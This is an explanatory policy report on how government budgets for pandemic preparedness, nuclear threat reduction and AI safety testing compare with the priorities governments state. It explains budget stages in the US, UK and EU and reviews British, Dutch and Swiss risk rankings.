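# What governments spend on pandemics, nuclear risk and AI safety, compared with what they say

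## The three risks and how to read a government budget

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

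The statement commits no government to anything and names no sum of money. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Governments publish some evidence of their effort in budgets and staff numbers. They also state which risks concern them in joint declarations and in risk registers, which are official lists of national dangers, usually with scores for likelihood and impact. The importance a government gives a risk in these declarations and registers is its stated priority. Comparing stated priorities with spending takes some care, because protection means something different for each risk and because one programme can have several budget figures, all of them correct.

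### What protection consists of

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across many countries, as Covid-19 did from 2020. Governments prepare by paying for laboratories and reporting networks that spot new pathogens, for stockpiles of masks and medicines, and for vaccines, drugs and tests that companies would seldom develop alone, since nobody buys them until an emergency. In the United States, much of this work falls to ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, and to BARDA, the authority within ASPR that funds vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. Once a disease is spreading, governments spend far more on response, which includes treatment, mass vaccination and support for households. A figure that combines preparedness and response is a poor guide to how ready a country was beforehand.

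Nuclear war is harder to budget for because governments disagree about what protects against it. Nuclear-armed states argue that their weapons prevent war by deterring attack. Another kind of protection is threat reduction, which means securing nuclear material, preventing the spread of weapons, verifying treaties and countering nuclear terrorism. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains warheads and also runs threat reduction programmes, so people can cite its total budget as spending on either kind of protection.

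The catastrophe people fear from advanced AI has no precedent. The main worries are that people will use AI systems to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and that the systems will escape human control. Private companies build nearly all the most capable models, so the role of governments is to test them for dangerous abilities, fund safety research, write standards and, in some places, enforce legal duties on developers. The UK's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was first called the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and had become CAISSI by November 2026, but this report calls it CAISI from here on.

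### From request to outturn in the United States

The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter published with the President's annual budget, describes in detail the several stages that US public money moves through. The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

The budget process starts with the President's request. The President normally sets guidelines in late spring, agencies submit their bids to the White House budget office, and the budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. The basic choices in a request are therefore more than a year old when the fiscal year opens. The request is not binding, and Congress can raise or lower a sum, abolish a programme, or add one the President didn't ask for.

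Congress usually passes a separate authorisation, a law that permits a programme and often suggests a sum but doesn't provide the money. Press releases tend to leave unclear whether money has been provided or only authorised. SCSP (2024), a US think tank on technology competition, found that many science agencies with AI research programmes were receiving less than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorised for them.

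The money comes from appropriations acts, and a sum in one of these is enacted. In these acts Congress grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money, without fixing when the money is paid out. An agency signs a contract or awards a grant (an obligation) and pays the bill later (an outlay). For fiscal 2027 the President proposed $8,346 billion in new budget authority across the whole government. The budget office expected agencies to pay out $6,526 billion of it within the year and the remaining $1,820 billion afterwards. Another $1,567 billion of that year's outlays would come from authority Congress had granted earlier. An agency can therefore spend more in a year than Congress gave it for that year, and a deep cut may take several years to show up in its payments.

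Congress usually misses the 1 October deadline for passing appropriations bills. It then turns to a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds agencies at the previous year's funding, prorated for the period it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) lists at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. These laws normally bar agencies from starting new activities, though Congress can write exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies. For fiscal 2025 a stopgap ran to the end of the year, so an "enacted" figure for that year is often the 2024 figure carried forward.

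A sum can change again after enactment. A supplemental is money voted outside the normal annual budget, usually after an emergency begins. A rescission takes money back; in 2025 Congress rescinded $9.4 billion at the President's proposal. This report uses the British word "outturn" for what an agency in any country has spent by year end. US documents normally list this as "actual" outlays, though some tables give actual obligations instead, and the two can differ a good deal.

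### Plans for several years in London and Brussels

The British government plans its spending before legislating for it. The Treasury, the UK finance ministry, sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a Spending Review. HM Treasury's *What is a Spending Review?* describes a 2024 commitment to fix day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets (buildings, equipment and other investment) for five, with a new review every two years. Because the reviews overlap, ministers can revise the later years of any budget. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29, but by October 2026 a Treasury minister was warning that some departments would face real-terms cuts in the 2027 review, according to PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026).

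A settlement has no legal basis. The Institute for Government's *Spending reviews* calls it a "statement of intent" that gains force only through the Estimates, the government's annual requests to Parliament. The UK financial year starts in April, but for 2026-27 the Treasury presented its main request on 29 April, and the *Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2026* followed on 15 July. Before each financial year starts, Parliament votes an advance to cover the gap, normally about 45 percent of the current year's spending, according to the Hansard Society, a body that studies Parliament. Supplementary Estimates adjust the sums in February, and the Treasury publishes actual spending, known as outturn, the following July.

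In practice the House of Commons has little influence over the budget. The Institute for Government cites a comparison of 36 legislatures that put the UK in the bottom quarter for budgetary power. So the gap between request and enactment, which is very informative in the US, is almost uninformative in Britain. The useful comparison in the UK is between the Spending Review plan, the February figure and the outturn.

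A seven-year law, the multiannual financial framework, caps the European Union's annual budgets. The current one covers 2021 to 2027. It sets separate limits on commitments (what the EU may promise to spend) and payments (what it may pay out), according to the Council of the EU's *The multiannual financial framework*. These correspond roughly to budget authority and outlays in the US. If no new framework is ready when the old one ends, the last year's ceilings continue to apply. That rule may soon matter because the next framework, which would cover 2028 to 2034 and total nearly €2 trillion, has not been agreed. EU leaders ended their November 2026 summit without a deal and will return to it on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). EU figures for 2028 onwards are proposals at least until then.

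| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for several years | Projections only | Spending Review, without legal force | Seven-year framework, legally binding ceilings |
| Request | President's budget | Main Estimates | Commission's draft annual budget |
| Enacted | Appropriations acts | Supply and Appropriation Acts | Annual budget agreed by Parliament and Council |
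| Extra money during the year | Supplemental | Supplementary Estimates | Amending budget |
| Spent | Outlays | Outturn | Payments |

### One programme with four true figures

As an invented example, an American office looks for new viruses in airport waste water. Last year Congress gave it $50 million, and this year the President requests $100 million. Congress has not passed a full-year bill by October, so a continuing resolution funds the first 73 days, a fifth of the year, at last year's rate. The office receives $10 million for that period and may not open the new sites that the request was meant to pay for. In December Congress enacts $60 million for the whole year, including that $10 million. By the end of September the office has paid out $55 million and committed the other $5 million in signed contracts. It employs 40 people.

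The figures 100, 60, 55 and 40 are all true of this office. A minister announcing a new commitment will quote the $100 million request. A critic can say that Congress cut the programme by 40 percent from the request, and a defender can say that Congress raised it by 20 percent from last year. The outturn of $55 million looks like an underspend, but the remaining $5 million will be paid out next year. The office spends nearly $1.4 million per employee, so it must be passing most of its money on to laboratories and contractors. A foreign counterpart with $40 million and 200 scientists of its own would rank below it on money and far above it on staff.

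### Prices, currencies and staff

A nominal sum is the cash figure, and a real-terms sum is that figure adjusted for inflation. If Congress held the invented office at $50 million for four years while prices rose by 3 percent a year, its budget would end up buying what $44.4 million bought at the start. That is a cut of about 11 percent, but it would not appear in any budget table. A department facing a "real-terms cut" may still receive more cash than the year before.

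Exchange rates can also change a programme's dollar value even when the programme stays the same. A British programme of £60 million is worth $75 million at $1.25 to the pound and $81 million at $1.35. Purchasing power conversions are meant to correct for price differences between countries. They work well for salaries, because a scientist costs much less in some countries than in others, but badly for computer chips, which sell at close to a world price. An AI testing institute pays for both, so neither exchange rates nor purchasing power conversions are clearly right for it.

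Staff numbers are useful mainly because they can be compared without converting currencies. The standard unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), in which two people working half time count as one. But government tables seldom include contractors or university researchers on public grants, and some include posts the agency hopes to fill.

### Narrow and broad counts

The largest differences between published totals usually come from scope. A narrow count includes only programmes whose main purpose is reducing the risk, while a broad count adds programmes that contribute indirectly. For pandemics, a broad count might include basic virology, seasonal flu vaccination and hospital capacity. For nuclear war, it might include missile warning satellites and, for those who accept that deterrence prevents war, the weapons themselves. For AI, it could include much of a government's computer science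 budget, most of which aims to make AI more capable.

Official accounts do little to settle what counts as spending on each risk. SCSP, which wants more federal money for AI research and so has reason to track current funding closely, complained that agencies lack standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress authorises and appropriates. In Britain, DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that includes AISI, notes that parliamentary rules assign each budget to a single heading even when the spending serves several aims. Outsiders therefore have to decide what to count, and their choices can change which of the three risks appears best funded.

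### The counting rules

These rules apply to every figure from here on.

- A figure carries its country, fiscal year, stage (requested, enacted or spent) and scope. US sums for fiscal 2027 are requests unless Congress has enacted them.
- An authorisation is permission, and never counts as money.
- Comparisons set like stages side by side. Where governments publish different stages, the text names the mismatch.
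- Supplementals stay apart from regular annual budgets, and a total for several years stays apart from a single year's sum.
- Sums are nominal and in the currency of the government concerned unless the text gives a conversion or an inflation adjustment.
- The narrow count comes first. For nuclear risk it means threat reduction, with weapons spending on a separate line.
- Staff figures are FTEs where a government publishes them. Otherwise they are head counts, labelled as such.

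## Three views of the gap between words and money

People who accept all of these counting rules and read the same budget tables can still disagree about what it means when a government signs declarations about a danger but spends very little on it. The underfunding view is that the government spends too little on something it has good reason to fear. The poor-measure view is that the budget is the wrong place to look, because much of the protection costs the treasury almost nothing. The true-ranking view is that the budget reflects the government's real priorities, and signing declarations is easy. Few people fully accept any one of these views, and several writers supply arguments for more than one.

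### The underfunding view

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, both researchers on catastrophic risk, write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes, by which they mainly mean nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They apply a test the government already uses. When US agencies write rules on road safety or pollution, they put a money value on small reductions in people's risk of dying and compare it with what the rule costs. Shulman and Thornley do the same for a list of protective programmes and find that the benefits are well above the cost.

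Many people who worry about extinction argue for preventing it because vast numbers of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use that argument, because many voters reject it and because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Their own case works even if only people now alive count. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They base this mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the coming century. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics.

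This argument measures budgets against a cost-benefit standard, so it would hold even if no government had ever signed a declaration about AI or pandemics. The claim that a government falls short of its own words needs separate evidence.

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), given at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh offers five reasons why societies spend so little on such large dangers. The people with most to lose from extinction are not yet born, so they can't vote or pay. Each country can hope that others will pay for safety that benefits everyone. Firms and states gain more from dangerous capabilities than from defences against them. Insurers can price house fires from long records, but no such records exist for extinction risks, so officials may underestimate the odds. And a government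 that prevents a disaster has nothing dramatic to show for it.

Covid-19 is the best evidence in the lecture. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked the protective equipment, testing capacity and data systems to respond quickly. Although Leigh is a member of a government, he gives no sum for Australia in his closing priorities. He suggests that a country of Australia's size specialise, for instance in biosecurity or AI evaluation.

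US government spending on AI safety is unusually easy to compare with what the government says, because the Trump administration wrote the tasks down. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI much of the work of keeping up with advanced AI, including recruiting experts, building tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring American and foreign models. In 2026 the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) estimated that all those tasks would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a bare version. By its count CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including $10 million appropriated by Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP concedes that the plan sets out what agencies "should" do and is not legally binding.

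IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it matched the share of total government spending that Britain gives AISI, though IFP itself asks for a tenth of that. The comparison is a poor argument for the larger sum, because the cost of testing depends on how many models there are and how hard they are to test, not on how much a government spends on things like pensions.

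Its account of recent events is more persuasive. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks unaided, the White House hastily assembled a task force. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends US critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. More money for CAISI might have led to earlier warning, but it wouldn't by itself have given another agency access to the model.

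### The poor-measure view

The arguments against judging governments by their spending are scattered, and come mostly from people who were arguing about something else. One is that some important protections are nearly free. Shulman and Thornley's measures against nuclear war include taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, reviving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and keeping AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. A president could take the missiles off alert next week with little effect on the budget. Against engineered pandemics, Leigh lists screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening international norms against biological weapons.

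Rules can also shift costs away from the government. If a law requires AI developers to test their models before release, the developers pay for the tests, and the public accounts show only the regulators' salaries. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restrictions on AI companies attract governments partly because the companies carry the burden and the executive can act alone. They prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences in places such as hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Building it requires legislation and public money. A government that chose restriction would therefore show less spending in its budget than one that chose resilience, even if both took the danger equally seriously.

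Companies may pay for some safety without any law. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, grants that frontier developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would damage their reputations and bring on regulation, but says that relying on the market alone has serious limitations. Leigh's third reason explains one of them. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals and everyone else, so it will spend too little on it.

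Protection also costs a different amount for each risk. Shulman and Thornley project that their full list of measures would cost the US less than $10 billion over ten years for nuclear risk, at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and about $300 billion for pandemics. Most of the pandemic money would go on vaccines, protective equipment and a national system for spotting new pathogens in water and sewage. A government that followed their advice exactly would therefore spend about thirty times as much on pandemics as on AI, although AI is the greater danger according to the estimates they rely on. This means that even a government that has done everything right won't have a budget that ranks risks by how dangerous they are. Its spending on a risk can still be compared with what protection against that risk would cost, as IFP does for CAISI.

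Deterrence raises a different difficulty, because counting it as prevention changes the total. In 1955 Winston Churchill predicted that under nuclear deterrence "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". If he was right, the money that nuclear-armed states spend on warheads, submarines and bombers helps prevent nuclear war, and nobody could call that risk neglected. Mueller (2018), a political scientist, quotes the prediction and disagrees, arguing in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* that the world didn't need nuclear weapons to avoid a third world war. Budget tables can't settle this disagreement, but they can show how much the total depends on it.

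Rules and treaties may be more expensive than they look, which weakens them as an excuse for a small budget. Narayanan and Kapoor note that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. A handbook from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that aggressive efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can cost far more than the spread itself would. Governments do spend this money, but under headings such as foreign affairs and defence, where few people would think to count it.

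A government that prefers AI rules to spending still has to employ people who can tell whether developers are obeying them, and this effort shows up in budgets and staff numbers. IFP puts the full cost of each technical specialist at CAISI at about $350,000 a year. The poor-measure view is also easy to abuse, since a minister can always point to some effort that nobody has counted. It is convincing only when its holder can name the rule, treaty or private spending that reduces the risk.

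### The true-ranking view

Economists can learn how much people value their safety by asking them, or by watching what they buy and which jobs they take. People who hold the true-ranking view apply the second method to governments. They argue that a budget is better evidence of what a government cares about than a declaration, because signing a declaration costs almost nothing, while every budget line takes money from something else.

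The clearest support for this view comes from officials who say that something else matters more. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The AI Action Plan is a strategy for keeping American dominance in AI. For a government with that aim, giving a testing centre $15 million may be a deliberate choice. But the same administration asked Congress to give the centre $27 million for fiscal 2027, so $15 million was not its preferred figure.

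Others think the small budget is correct because the danger is small or unproven. The best-known argument of this kind is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will spread over decades because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They also argue that people can stay in control without drastic policies. They call the risk of catastrophe from an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended "speculative". They think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust matter far more.

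Of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, their criticism of probability estimates bears most directly on budgets. Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, sets out three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, deduce the odds from a reliable model, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, or rely on personal judgement. Only personal judgement is available for human extinction by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Towards the extremes of their estimates, the two groups differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Taken at face value, even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would justify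 raising spending on it "by orders of magnitude", but Narayanan and Kapoor think that would be very unwise on so little evidence.

Leigh agrees that nobody has an actuarial record for extinction but draws the opposite conclusion. A species that goes extinct cannot learn from its mistake, so he sees uncertainty as a reason to spend more on prevention. The disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof, and better forecasts alone would not end it. It is sharper for AI than for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley note that the world has seen about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, and they think that record alone justifies their pandemic programmes.

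The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to *AI as Normal Technology*. It disputes six claims, including that one can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority, and that governments shouldn't prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. In a later keynote in July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

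In a note that September, Narayanan still saw no sign that an explosion of machine intelligence was close. He observed that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, without the surge in output that people had expected. But he also wrote that regulating a fully closed loop of self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), denying that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligent AI at all. Even if he is right, IFP's case for its request still holds, since it is based on cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign models.

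Narayanan and Kapoor give the true-ranking view its best argument about extinction, but they do not defend present budgets, and on most other matters they are closer to the underfunding view. In 2025 they asked for more public funding of research on AI risks and noted the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention. In 2026 they called on policymakers to "invest heavily" in resilience and described the US record so far as underwhelming, which they blamed on decades of accumulated procedure and veto points in Washington.

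Mueller is an awkward ally for a similar reason. He thinks both critics and supporters of nuclear weapons have vastly exaggerated their importance, since few states want them and they seem to be out of terrorists' reach. Someone who accepts this will not worry much about modest budgets for threat reduction. But Mueller also thinks the nuclear obsession has been enormously expensive, so for him the weapons budget reflects exaggerated fear. In a reply in *The National Interest*, the nuclear policy specialist Joseph Cirincione conceded part of the case, agreeing that politicians, reporters and experts often hype dangers to national security and that the alarm does harm.

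On pandemics, sceptics have a specific sum to object to. In 2022 a panel that advises the G20 group of large economies estimated that the world needed at least $34 billion a year in extra public money for prevention, preparedness and response. No legislature has approved that sum. The panel repeated its appeal in 2025, arguing that "pandemic risks continue to rise". The Brownstone Institute's *Closing the Deal* quotes that line to attack it. The article draws on *Closing the Deal?* (2026) by REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that re-examines the evidence for such requests.

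The project's journal abstract, *The current pandemic preparedness agenda risks equity and public health outcomes* (2026), describes a similar request from the World Health Organization and the World Bank as a "diversion of resources" when health money is short. The University of Leeds' *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* advises governments not to rush into new schemes until the assumptions behind the costs have been properly assessed. The Leeds researchers support preparedness in proportion to demonstrated need. On their reasoning, a health ministry that declines to pay its share of the $34 billion may be setting its priorities sensibly.

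If any of these arguments holds, a low figure might be right. The true-ranking view is the stronger claim that a government chose the figure because it weighed the risk and found it minor. That is hard to reconcile with how budgets are made. In the US, for example, the President signs the declarations but Congress votes the money. When a stopgap bill carries an old sum forward, as in fiscal 2025, we can learn little from the figure about what anyone thinks of the danger now.

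### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five questions.

1. Do governments rank these risks at all? The true-ranking view requires a ranking in the budget, and the charge that governments betray their own words requires one in the declarations. There may be neither. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, for one, names all three without putting them in order. If no finance ministry ever compares the three, a small budget for one of them is not a verdict on the others.

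2. What counts as spending on them? Warheads are the largest case, since people who believe in deterrence and people who don't will add up the same accounts and get different totals.

3. Does the gap survive a change of count? If one risk stays poorest under narrow and broad counts, in staff as well as money, and after allowing for what protection costs, the poor-measure view loses most of its force. If the order flips whenever the count changes, there is much less for the other two views to explain.

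4. Is the cause public preference or budget machinery? If voters would rather have the money elsewhere, the budget is a fair record of what the country wants. If stopgap laws, organised interests and weak administration hold the sums in place, the low figure may be nobody's choice. Leigh's point about invisible success falls awkwardly between the two, since politicians who neglect prevention may be responding accurately to voters who never notice it.

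5. Would more money be worth it? This question is independent of the others. A government can weigh a risk carefully and still get it wrong, and an accidental budget can turn out to be about right. For AI the answer depends heavily on how much trust to put in probabilities that nobody can check, and for pandemics on whether the panels have costed their requests properly. It also depends on whether an agency could use the money. CAISI would have to hire senior researchers at salaries above the normal federal ceiling, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that Washington is currently any good at the kind of coordination that resilience requires.

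## How governments rank pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Whether a government's budget contradicts its stated priorities depends partly on whether it has ranked the risks. Some governments, including those of Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, publish long lists of risks scored on common scales, so readers can see which risks they rank higher. The British government also explains its calculations in enough detail for readers to check them. Other governments publish lists of threats without scores. Leaders also sign declarations and give speeches, but these usually address one danger at a time and seldom compare it with others.

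### How Britain scores a risk

The UK government published the latest edition of its National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and is aimed mainly at emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups (UK government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026). It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026).

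The UK's *National Risk Register* (2025) sets out the government's method for ranking risks, and the 2026 edition keeps the same likelihood bands. Officials start by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. The 2026 scenario for a pandemic is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

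The department responsible for the risk then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once. For accidents and natural hazards, it uses data and modelling to look five years ahead. For deliberate acts such as terrorism, it looks only two years ahead because those threats change faster, and officials weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. In both cases, officials convert the resulting percentage to a score from 1 to 5.

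To assess impact, officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage, disruption to essential services and damage to Britain's international relations, and combine these into one overall score. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results before the government plots each risk on a grid. The deaths and costs below are the government's examples of what each impact score means.

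| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band on these scales is about five times higher than the one below, and the thresholds for deaths also rise about fivefold with each step. If deaths were the only harm, a risk one step higher on both scales would have about 25 times as many expected deaths, although the two risks would be next to each other on the grid.

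The government assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two, so their likelihood scores aren't quite like-for-like, although it says that using the same 1 to 5 scale allows such a comparison. If the danger is constant, a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years is roughly 1 to 6 percent a year, while the same chance over two years is roughly 2.5 to 13 percent a year. A cyberattack on data centres, a new entry in the 2026 register, has the same likelihood score as a pandemic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But if both are at the same point in that band, the attack is more than twice as likely in any single year.

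A bigger problem for comparing pandemics, nuclear war and AI is that the top score on the impact scale has no upper limit. An event that killed 2,000 people in Britain and one that killed 20 million would both score 5 for deaths. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more rests on disasters far above the minimum for a 5, and the register's scores don't show how much worse those would be.

### Pandemics at the top, nuclear war mostly abroad

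The UK government gives a pandemic the maximum impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4. The only other risk with both scores is the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water, whose impact score officials raised to 5 in this edition. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes the two as the most severe risks Britain faces. In its first assessment of health threats, published in June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential first among dangers to the nation's health over the next five years.

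Shulman and Thornley put the historical rate of pandemics as bad as Covid-19 at about one per century, or roughly 1 percent a year, which is at the bottom of the register's implied range of 1 to 6 percent. Officials appear to think the danger is at least as high as the historical record suggests, even for a scenario in which half the country falls ill.

The published grid in the 2025 edition has no separate score for a pandemic that somebody starts on purpose. The government counts biological attacks among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, which it groups by size. It plots each group at the average of the scenarios inside it, partly to protect sensitive information. The government does rate the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, giving it a "limited" impact and a likelihood below 0.2 percent.

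Several entries mention "nuclear", but most cover accidents at power stations, attacks on those stations or radiation drifting in from abroad rather than nuclear war. The only published score for a nuclear strike by a state is for "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes a country that launches first because it wrongly believes an attack is imminent.

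The 2026 grid gives this risk an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1 to 5 percent, the same as heatwaves and flooding. A year earlier, the government put the likelihood one band higher, at 5 to 25 percent. The guide's summary of the 2026 changes doesn't mention the reduction, although the guide names nuclear miscalculation as an example of a highly damaging conflict.

Nuclear war scores only 4 for impact because officials count mainly the effects inside Britain, even when the event happens elsewhere. A strike in another part of the world could kill millions there and still do less harm in Britain than a national power cut, which scores 5. The score is a reasonable measure of what British emergency planners would have to deal with, but it greatly understates the government's concern about nuclear war.

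The British government has not published a score for a nuclear attack on Britain itself. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, also from 2023, mentions a separate nuclear attack scenario in a footnote. Even the conventional attack's position on the risk grid is classified. Ministers may therefore have a full ranking, including nuclear war, that the public cannot see.

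### Why Britain doesn't score AI

The British government's risk register covers acute risks such as pandemics and nuclear strikes, which are single events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 chronic risks without scoring their likelihood or impact. The government's chief scientific adviser and the Cabinet Office developed a separate method for these risks, based on workshops and future scenarios, because they thought the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that are so entangled and long-lasting.

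The AI chapter covers the most capable general models. It discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and a possible arms race between countries. A diagram of connections to other risks includes the possible use of AI to design a biological weapon. The chapter doesn't discuss systems escaping human control.

In February 2026 an MP asked in a written question whether the next register would include that possibility. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science department's own AI risk register already contained loss-of-control scenarios, but he didn't give a score for them. The new national register, published in July, still classed AI as a chronic risk.

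The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, which suits effects such as job losses and a slow decline of trust in the media, since they don't call for an emergency response. But an AI-assisted biological attack would be as sudden as any other attack, and a system escaping control might be too. The government therefore requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. This means the scores for cyberattacks and CBRN attacks already include AI's contribution. Nobody outside government can tell how large that contribution is, or whether British officials consider AI more or less dangerous than a pandemic.

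### Dutch and Swiss rankings

The Dutch national risk analysis, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), also puts pandemics near the top, using a different method. It comes from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network with seven research institutes and intelligence services at its core. The network's experts rated more than sixty scenarios on five-step scales for likelihood and for damage to six national interests, which range from physical safety to the international legal order.

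The pandemic scenario is a slightly worse version of Covid-19, with vaccines harder to get. The experts rated it "catastrophic" and "somewhat likely", the middle step for likelihood. Along with flooding from the sea, it has the largest impact of any scenario. It is also one of nine that stand out for combining high impact with high likelihood, including wildfires, hurricanes and an attack on a cloud computing provider. The analysts say the nine are in no order of importance, and they leave it to the people who write the security strategy to decide whether likelihood or impact should matter more.

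Like Britain, the Netherlands scores a foreign nuclear war. In the Dutch scenario, Saudi Arabia and Iran use nuclear weapons against each other. Experts rated its impact "very serious", one step below the top. The British score for nuclear miscalculation is also one step below the top, even though the Dutch method counts damage to international order, one of its six main interests. The Dutch scenario is outside both the leading nine and the next group the analysts single out.

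AI appears as a latent threat, in the form of advanced AI-based cyberattacks, with no score. The contents list of the companion volume on military threats, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Themarapportage internationale en militaire dreigingen* (2022), includes a nuclear war caused by an AI miscalculation, labelled a "wild card".

The expert sessions behind these judgements took place in January and February 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that this analysis, and the security strategy built on it, are still the framework for the whole government. The government's official comparison of risks is therefore more than four years old, and its omission of most AI dangers is weak evidence of what ministers think now.

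Of the three countries, only Switzerland publishes a numbered ranking. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 44 hazards by 265 specialists. They estimated how much damage a major event of each kind would do and how often to expect one, then combined the two into an expected loss in Swiss francs per year. A pandemic ranks first and a long electricity shortage second, both far ahead of an earthquake in third. The Swiss and British governments agree on the importance of a pandemic but score different scenarios, with a quarter of the population infected in the Swiss one and half the population falling ill in the British one.

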